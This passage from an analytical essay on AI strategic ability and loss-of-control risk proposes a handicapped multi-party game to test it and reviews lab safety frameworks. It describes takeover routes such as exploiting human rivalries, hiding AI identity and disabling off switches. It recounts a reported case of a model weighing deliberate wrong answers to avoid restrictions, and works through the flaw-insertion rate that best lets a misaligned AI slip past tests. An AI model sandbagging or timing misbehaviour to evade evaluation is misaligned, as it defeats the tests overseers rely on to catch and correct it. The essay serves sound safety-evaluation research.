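- **Survival.** Some human values require people to stay alive to decide how to use the resources they have won. An AI with a fixed goal has no such need.
- **Persuasion.** Some goals are easier to argue for than others, which helps whoever holds them as long as people's opinions matter.
- **Threats.** Taylor's argument requires a zero-sum contest. In other contests, an AI could threaten to destroy things that people value much more than it does.

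The last problem comes from Schelling's point about threats. If people need the planet and an AI doesn't, people can't credibly match the AI's threat to ruin it.

Rivalry between people is also a problem for the argument. Suppose two hostile blocs of countries each control 49.5% of the resources, the AI controls 1%, and any two of the three can overpower the third. The AI is then as valuable an ally as either bloc, like a party with 2% of the votes between two with 49% each. The blocs could prevent this by agreeing not to make deals with the AI, but each would be tempted to break the agreement.

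People also have to notice a strategy before they can copy it, and by then a secret one may have succeeded. To match an AI that acts in seconds, they would have to let their own AI act without approval, and so rely on its loyalty when they were least able to check it.

AI could copy people's improvements as well, as the author of *Not all capabilities will be created equal* pointed out.

### How much material can skill replace in chess?

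Chess is one of the few contests in which people have measured how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. The stronger side starts with fewer pieces, and the measure is how large this handicap must be to make the game even. According to Astral Codex Ten, when computers first beat the human champion, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put people back ahead. Chess programs have since improved and can now give the best human players a handicap of about 2.4 pawns.

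A handicap of 2.4 pawns is surprisingly small. Players traditionally count a knight or bishop as 3 pawns, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so each side starts with 39 pawns' worth of material, excluding the king. A program that gives up 2.4 starts with 36.6, or 48.4% of the material on the board. Chess programs have been superhuman for almost thirty years, but they can spare only about 6% of their material against the best human players.

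Results from matches are roughly consistent with this. In 2016 the program Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's best players, by 2½–1½ with handicaps smaller than a knight. In 2020 it started each game against the grandmaster David Smerdon without one of its knights and lost 5–1. Programs can overcome larger handicaps in fast games, where people make more mistakes. Versions of the program Leela that developers trained to play without a queen have beaten grandmasters in quick online games. A normal program is designed to choose moves against perfect replies, so it rates every move as losing when it is a queen down. These versions instead choose moves that lead to positions in which people make mistakes.

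A grandmaster with an extra 2.4 pawns would win almost every game if they could consult a program as strong as their opponent. This supports Barak and Edelman's point about people with AI tools, provided that the tools are as strong as the opposing AI and on humanity's side. But humanity's resources are less reassuring in a real conflict than they would be in chess, because a side can gain more resources along the way, hide an army or persuade its opponent's forces to defect.

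### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a 2020 essay that conquests such as those of Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro are precedents for an AI takeover. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he took the capital of an empire of several million people. In 1532 Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa with 168 men. The Spaniards knew little about the region, began with a tiny share of its resources and were divided among themselves. Kokotajlo thinks their technology and cunning were better than their opponents', but not enormously so.

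Historians dispute how much the Spaniards' skill explains their conquests of the Aztecs and Incas. By the final siege of the Aztec capital, tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities were fighting alongside Cortés, far outnumbering the Spaniards. These allies had their own reasons to want the Aztecs defeated, so one could also describe the war as a local rebellion with Spanish help. Smallpox had killed much of the capital's population, including an emperor. The Incas had just fought a civil war. Part of the Spaniards' advantage also came from resources rather than strategy, since they had steel and horses.

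The famous cases are also a biased sample. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. If most small expeditions failed, the conquests are evidence that such a victory is possible, but not that a skilled force should expect one.

Even the sceptical account is not very reassuring, because it shows how a small force can win with other people's soldiers. The Tlaxcalans gained from the alliance at first, but the war left Spain in control of them as well. The comparison with AI is weakest on trust. Cortés could eat with his allies, marry into their families and fight beside them. An AI would have to win allies who knew their governments were trying to shut it down, though it might do so by hiding that it was an AI.

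### What the two sides disagree about

Barak and Edelman, and Narayanan and Kapoor, think the best people are already near the limit of how well anyone can predict events. AI Futures Project thinks much better prediction is possible. Forecasting contests can only partly settle this disagreement, because a forecaster in a contest just watches events, whereas a strategist can also influence them.

Steckler's obstacles would take years to remove, while Christiano thinks a takeover could happen within six to twelve months. A paper on international security from OpenAI considers a future in which a century of military science happens every decade. Then the last of twelve planned American nuclear submarines would be out of date before its first deployment. However, rapid progress would help people as well as the AI, and if a takeover came very soon, most weapons would still need human crews.

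The number of copies matters too, as Karnofsky argued. Chess handicaps compare one player with another, so they don't measure the advantage of an opponent that can give every official in a government its full attention at once. But unlike people, copies of one model all have the same weaknesses, so anyone who found a flaw like KataGo's could use it against every copy.

The greatest disagreement may be about how much control people will hand over to AI. As Morgan S points out, an AI in charge of a large robot army would need to do little more than disable its off switch. Steckler and Cotra disagree more about whether any government would create such an army than about how dangerous it would be.

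Governments might do so without deciding to. Rodriguez's guest Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues that competition in war pushes armed forces to remove people from decisions, whether or not they want to. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports an example from Michael Hiatt, an executive at a company that makes defences against drones. When drones attack in large numbers, operators may have only seconds to respond. Hiatt expects people to approve decisions at first, and later only to start the system and let it run. Every base facing such attacks would have the same good reason to make this change.

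## What would a test of strategic ability aimed at loss of control look like?

An AI attempting a takeover would face governments, companies and a public with different aims. These opponents would have their own AI tools and could change their response as they learned what the AI was doing. The contest might last for months without agreed rules, and the AI would probably begin with little money or equipment. A useful test needs the same features. Each feature already appears in some contest, but no published test seems to combine them all.

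| Feature of the threat | What the test needs | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and companies want different things | At least three parties with different goals, free to make and break deals | Diplomacy |
| People adapt once they notice | Opponents who can study earlier moves and change their plans | Defending a network against human attackers |
| The contest lasts for months | Games long enough for plans and reputations to matter | Vending-Bench Arena |
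| Nobody has written the rules down | Rules that no model met in training | GENSTRAT |
| People have AI systems too | Human teams with AI tools | Human hackers who supervise AI agents |
| The AI starts with little | Handicaps that show how much disadvantage its skill can overcome | Chess without a knight or a queen |

Software can generate new rules fairly easily, as *GENSTRAT* does for two-player betting games. In the games small enough to solve exactly, the leading models already did as well as an equilibrium strategy would, so harder games are needed to tell them apart. The generated rules also contained mistakes; for example, twelve rulebooks misstated when a hidden cost is deducted. A model that reasons well can still make a bad move if it has read a wrong rule, so people should play each new game before using it as a test.

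Another way to keep answers out of a model's training is to ask about things that haven't happened yet. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a contest in which leading models judged the prospects of new ventures substantially better than experienced managers and MBA-trained investors did. Nobody in that contest was trying to make the forecasts fail. The study also notes that nobody knows who the best human strategist is, so there is no equivalent of Kasparov to test a model against. A tester therefore needs results from many good teams instead of a match against one champion.

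Having AI models play the human side would be much cheaper. But *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared models with published records of human play in simplified races to develop AI, and found that the models followed more extreme policies and varied less than people did. An AI that beat these models might still be unprepared for people. Models are good enough for trial runs, as long as people play in the actual test.

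### Five parties and a handicap

Suppose a tester invents ten fictional regions, each with its own rules. In every region, two rival governments, an energy company, a bank and a news network share 100 units of money, fuel and staff. Each party has a private goal, such as opening a canal or blocking a law, that harms at least two of the other parties. The parties can trade, sign contracts, spy and lie. Each game lasts 60 rounds over five working days.

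The model under test takes one seat, and teams of three people take the other four. Each team has an AI assistant from a different developer, because copies of the model might favour one another. The test has four stages:

1. **Setting targets.** Human teams play each region five times, with 20 units for every party. This produces five scores for each seat, and the middle score becomes that seat's target. A sixth team of similar skill would have an even chance of beating it, so the target makes up for some seats being easier than others.
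2. **Choosing a handicap.** The model plays 200 trial games against other AI models from each of four starting points: 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 units. The other parties share the rest equally. The tester sets targets for these games in the same way, using games among the other models.
3. **Playing people.** The model plays 50 games against human teams from the chosen starting point, one in each seat of each region.
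4. **Comparing it with people.** A human team with AI tools takes the handicapped seat in another 50 games.

In the last three stages, the organisers announce after round 30 which party has the handicap, and offer the other four a bonus for stopping it. This simulates people noticing an AI and resisting it. It also tests whether the four can stay united, or whether the handicapped party can still win one of them over with an offer.

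The trial games might produce results like these:

| Model's starting units | Units for each rival | Games in which the model beat its target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 71% |
| 10 | 22.5 | 58% |
| 5 | 23.75 | 41% |
| 2.5 | 24.4 | 22% |

The model would need about 7 or 8 units to succeed half the time. The tester would choose 10 units for the games against people because that was the lowest starting point from which the model succeeded more than half the time.

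Now suppose the model beats its target in 25 of the 50 games against people, while human teams with the same handicap do so in 15. That result should raise concern. The model has half the usual resources, and a bonus gives its four opponents a reason to unite against it, yet it does as well as an ordinary team with neither disadvantage. It also leads the handicapped human teams by 20 percentage points, just outside the 19-point margin of error.

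The test needs a comparison with human teams because a weak party sometimes does well for reasons unrelated to skill. Stronger parties may ignore it, or need its vote to reach a majority. If human teams starting with 10 units also succeeded half the time, the model's success would be explained by the game rather than by its skill.

The tester also has to decide beforehand how large a lead should count as an alarm. If human teams succeed 30% of the time, the chances are roughly:

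| Lead that sets off the alarm | False alarm, if the model is no better than people | Correct alarm, if its true lead is 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 2% | 54% |
| 10 points | 16% | 87% |

The stricter rule would miss a dangerous model almost half the time. If the first response to an alarm were further testing, a false alarm would lead only to some more games, so the 10-point rule is better.

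The games with people would take 10,500 person-days, or $6.3 million if participants earned $600 a day. Thirty-five teams could finish them in 20 weeks. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of its *Safety & Security Chapter*. Finishing in 20 working days would take 175 teams, or 525 people. Patel's games of Blood on the Clocktower cost about $52 each. At ten times that price, the 800 trial games would cost about $415,000.

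Each human team would play about 20 games and learn from them, so the model should also be able to keep notes between games. The tester could repeat some games with a limit on how much and how fast the model writes. Such a limit removed the AI's lead over coached debaters in the persuasion trials. Here, it would show how much of the model's success came from writing more than its opponents.

Even 2.5% of a region's resources is far more than an escaped AI would start with, and five days is too short to test whether a model could build a power base over years. A high score would show that a model could overcome a known disadvantage against people who were trying to stop it. Predicting a takeover from that score would still require estimating what the model could acquire before anyone noticed.

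### Why a low score is ambiguous

If the model beats its target in only 8 of the 50 games, it may be unable to do better. It may also be unwilling to deceive people or abandon an ally, as some models seem to be in Diplomacy. Or it may be doing what evaluators call *sandbagging*, deliberately playing below its ability because it has recognised a test and expects a high score to lead to restrictions.

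A high score is less ambiguous than a low one, because a model can't keep beating good opponents without the skill to do so. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-off measurement as a lower bound on a model's ability, since better software and instructions might bring out more. More aggressive instructions made one small model far more successful at Diplomacy, so a tester should try several sets of instructions and several harnesses before concluding that a model lacks the skill.

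To detect unwillingness, the tester can separately measure how often a model attempts something and how well its attempts work. Google DeepMind (2026) did this when it tested manipulation on human participants. In the five-party game, the tester could record how often the model breaks promises and how much it gains when it does. Some regions could have goals that an honest player can reach through trade and alliances. If the model did well in those regions and badly in the others, unwillingness to deceive would be a likely explanation.

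Testers can also use a version of the model with fewer built-in restrictions. Under the European code, evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safety measures, if one exists. But in LieCraft, models became worse at achieving their goals after researchers altered them to refuse less often, so a low score from such a version might be due to damage to the model.

Sandbagging is the hardest of the three to rule out. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) reproduces an early example from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model had read that a high score in biology would prevent its release. It considered giving some wrong answers, then decided that the real test was probably whether it would follow instructions, and answered correctly. The evaluators knew this only because Claude had written out its reasoning. A model that did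 not reveal its reasoning could have given the same correct answers, or wrong ones, without anyone knowing why.

### Testing as a contest between evaluator and AI

Kovařík and colleagues analyse testing itself as a game. In their example, a company runs 1,000 tests on an AI that writes code, and customers will then use it 10,000 times. An aligned AI always tries to write secure code, while a misaligned one wants to insert security flaws once customers are using it. The company initially considers the two equally likely, and releases the AI only if the tests reveal no flaws.

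A naive safety argument assumes that a misaligned AI would insert a flaw into 1% of its answers, whatever the circumstances. Such an AI would pass 1,000 tests in a row only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a clean record would be very strong evidence that the AI is aligned.

The argument fails completely if the AI can recognise every test. A misaligned AI then writes secure code in the company's 1,000 tests and inserts flaws 10,000 times when it works for customers. An aligned AI would pass the same tests, so the chance that the AI is misaligned is still 50%.

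Now suppose the AI can't distinguish a test from real use and doesn't remember earlier answers. Game theorists call such forgetting *imperfect recall*, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) mentions AI testing as an application. The AI has to choose a single rate of misbehaviour for both tests and real use. Inserting more flaws would gain it more after release, but would also make the company more likely to catch it.

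| Share of answers with a flaw | Chance of passing every test | Average flaws if released | Average flaws, allowing for the chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |

A misaligned AI does best by inserting flaws at a rate of about 1 in 1,000. The company then catches it 63% of the time, and if it isn't caught, it inserts about 10 flaws instead of 10,000. A clean record lowers the chance of misalignment from 50% to 27%, which is useful but much less reassuring than the naive argument.

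These figures assume that a misaligned AI gains nothing from writing secure code for customers. Under Kovařík and colleagues' formula, if the AI valued each secure answer even a thousandth as much as a flaw, it would do best never to insert flaws, because it would lose too much by failing a test. The result of a test therefore depends heavily on what the AI wants, which is usually what the company is trying to find out.

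Real cases often lie between these extremes, because some situations contain clues about whether the AI is being tested. Suppose 1% of real uses contain something that could never appear in a test. A misaligned AI can pass every test by writing secure code whenever it sees no such clue, and insert flaws only in the roughly 100 real answers where it sees one. That is ten times as many flaws as when it could not recognise real use at all, and running more tests would not help. If the tests contain the clues instead, an AI that sees none will infer that it is probably in real use. It may then misbehave in a test without a clue, which gives the company a chance to catch it.

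The company may also see harm without recognising it. Kovařík and colleagues model this by giving the AI an option that does some harm but that the evaluator can't distinguish from good work. In this model, a misaligned AI never has a reason to do honest work, however many tests it faces. They warn that all these models are simplified, and caution against concluding that enough tests make any AI safe.

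The five-party test is close to their worst case, because any model would distinguish a fictional region from real use. A model disposed to hide its skill would therefore detect when to do so. Predicting how evaluators will respond to a score is also a strategic skill, so low scores are least reliable for the models that would be most dangerous.

Models that are weak strategists should be worse at hiding what they can do, which is a reason to start testing early. A tester would learn more from the scores of successive models, and of versions saved during training, than from one test of a finished model. If the scores rose for three generations and then fell while the models kept improving at forecasting, persuasion and planning, the fall would be a warning that the newer models might be hiding their ability.

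### What companies and regulators measure now

The main safety frameworks, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), cover parts of strategic ability, but none sets a threshold for the ability itself. The voluntary European code covers similar risks.

| Framework | Main risks covered | Closest it comes to strategic ability |
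|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | A "moderate capacity" for working towards goals independently and for subterfuge |
| OpenAI | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Acquiring resources "against active countermeasures" |
| Google | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Using details of its situation to get around basic oversight |
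| European code | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Lists "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" as a possible source of risk |

OpenAI's wording comes closest to the definition of strategic ability, because it mentions countermeasures, which imply an opponent. It is one of the examples given for the highest of three levels of loss-of-control risk, at which a model outperforms the most expert people on most complex projects. But OpenAI describes these levels as exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself. The framework also does not specify a contest that would show whether a model had reached the highest level.

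The European code is the only one of the four that names strategising. Companies that sign it must consider this ability when they identify risks, but the code does not prescribe a test for it. The code also lists a tendency to collude with other AI systems, which the five-party game could measure if models played two or more of the parties.

OpenAI and Google both call their approach to manipulation exploratory. OpenAI thinks monitoring a model after release may deal with manipulation better than testing it beforehand. Monitoring is reasonable for a propaganda campaign, which people can detect and stop, but it would come too late against an AI that needed to win over only a few officials.

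Cyber skill has had more influence on companies' decisions. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported early evidence that its model Astra might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber skill, and said this had made its work on safeguards more urgent. According to the essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, cyber skill was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment under the company's 2025 rules, so a model that was excellent at building alliances but mediocre at hacking would not have triggered them.

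System cards, the reports that companies publish about new models, sometimes include tests closer to strategy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes results from Vending-Bench, which tests long-term planning but has no competing sellers in its ordinary version. In the later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raises its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after it learned of unplanned incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. A planned test might have given this warning earlier.

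*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) combines misaligned motives, the ability to cause harm and the ability to evade monitoring into one score. The models it tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17, below its threshold for a substantial score. Two models with similar overall scores could differ considerably on the three components, so the separate scores are more useful for choosing safeguards.

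Separate tests can also miss a danger that comes from combining skills. A model that is only moderately good at hacking, persuasion and forecasting might still use a minor break-in to learn what two officials fear, predict which of them will give way, and offer that one a deal. But companies can test the three skills separately in days, whereas a five-party contest takes months. Anthropic gives a similar reason for focusing its threshold for automated research on AI research, which it says is easier to assess than other fields.

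### Should anyone build such a test?

Any game that scores strategic skill automatically can also train it. A developer could run the trial games millions of times, reinforce whatever wins, and produce a better strategist. Strat-Reasoner has shown that training on simple games improves a small model's play in related ones. A public ranking would also give developers a reason to improve their position, even if they never trained on the test itself.

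The games with people are harder to misuse directly, because nobody can run millions of them, but their records may be more dangerous. An AI has little data on how people respond while they are trying to stop it, and records of 100 games of organised resistance would begin to fill that gap. A company that runs the model on its own computers sees everything the model reads and writes, so an outside tester would need an enforceable agreement that the company will delete these records and never train on them.

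Kovařík and colleagues discuss another objection, that tests will stop working on superintelligent AI and meanwhile give people a false sense of safety. They think the evidence for this is far from conclusive. AI can help evaluators build more realistic tests, but it will also become better at recognising them, and nobody knows whether the tests or the AI's ability to recognise them will improve faster. The objection is a good reason not to rely on a low score when deciding to release a model, but a weaker reason not to run the test, since a high score would still be informative.

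Companies will probably make models better at strategy whether or not anyone tests them, since customers want agents that can negotiate and compete. Without a test, people may not learn how good the models have become until there is a real incident. The games would also give officials practice at resisting an AI together.

Some people want to increase AI's strategic ability deliberately, for the sake of safety. The computer engineer Wei Dai made this case in February 2026 in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*. Dai argued that a sufficiently competent AI might realise it isn't yet good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy to safely pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It might then help people bring about a worldwide pause.

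Dai had previously hoped to make AI better at philosophy, so it could guide people through the transition to more advanced systems. Like philosophy, high-level strategy is hard to train, because there is little real-world feedback and people have to judge the results. But Dai thinks strategy may be considerably easier to train than philosophy, because its aim is clearer and it builds on simpler strategic skills that developers can already train.

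The proposal is for AI systems to advise and persuade people, who would make the decision. It does not call for the systems to go on strike. Dai thinks companies could easily train away a refusal to do research, since they would regard it as disobedience.

Dai concedes that the plan would backfire if the AI were misaligned, because it could use its better strategy to take over. The plan is therefore meant for people who are fairly confident about near-human-level AI but worried about what comes after it. A test of strategic ability can't provide that confidence, because it doesn't measure the AI's goals.

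Readers raised other objections. One pointed out that plenty of people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea but can't coordinate the world, and feared that companies might train AI to underestimate the danger. Another suspected that an AI could improve itself a great deal in ways reasonably safe for itself, and so might see no need for a pause. A third expected strategic competence to rise with general ability anyway, and thought the harder task was building shared trust in AI advice through checks and institutions.

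The objection about coordination shows that Dai's proposal needs two abilities. Recognising that a race is dangerous takes good judgement about consequences, which an AI could have without being able to deceive anyone or outmanoeuvre a rival. Getting competing governments and companies to stop takes persuasion, coalition-building and credible promises, which are much the same skills that a takeover would need. Developers could train the judgement first and leave the negotiating to people. This would make the plan less powerful, but it would do less damage if they were wrong about the AI's goals.

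Testing doesn't require anyone to make a model more capable, so it carries less risk than Dai's plan. The case for testing is strongest if an independent body owns the games, keeps the rules and records secret, and tells the developer only whether the model exceeded the alarm level. Until such a test exists, and even afterward for any model that might be hiding its ability, people will have to rely more on limiting what an AI can access and what it is permitted to do, as Stix and colleagues recommend.
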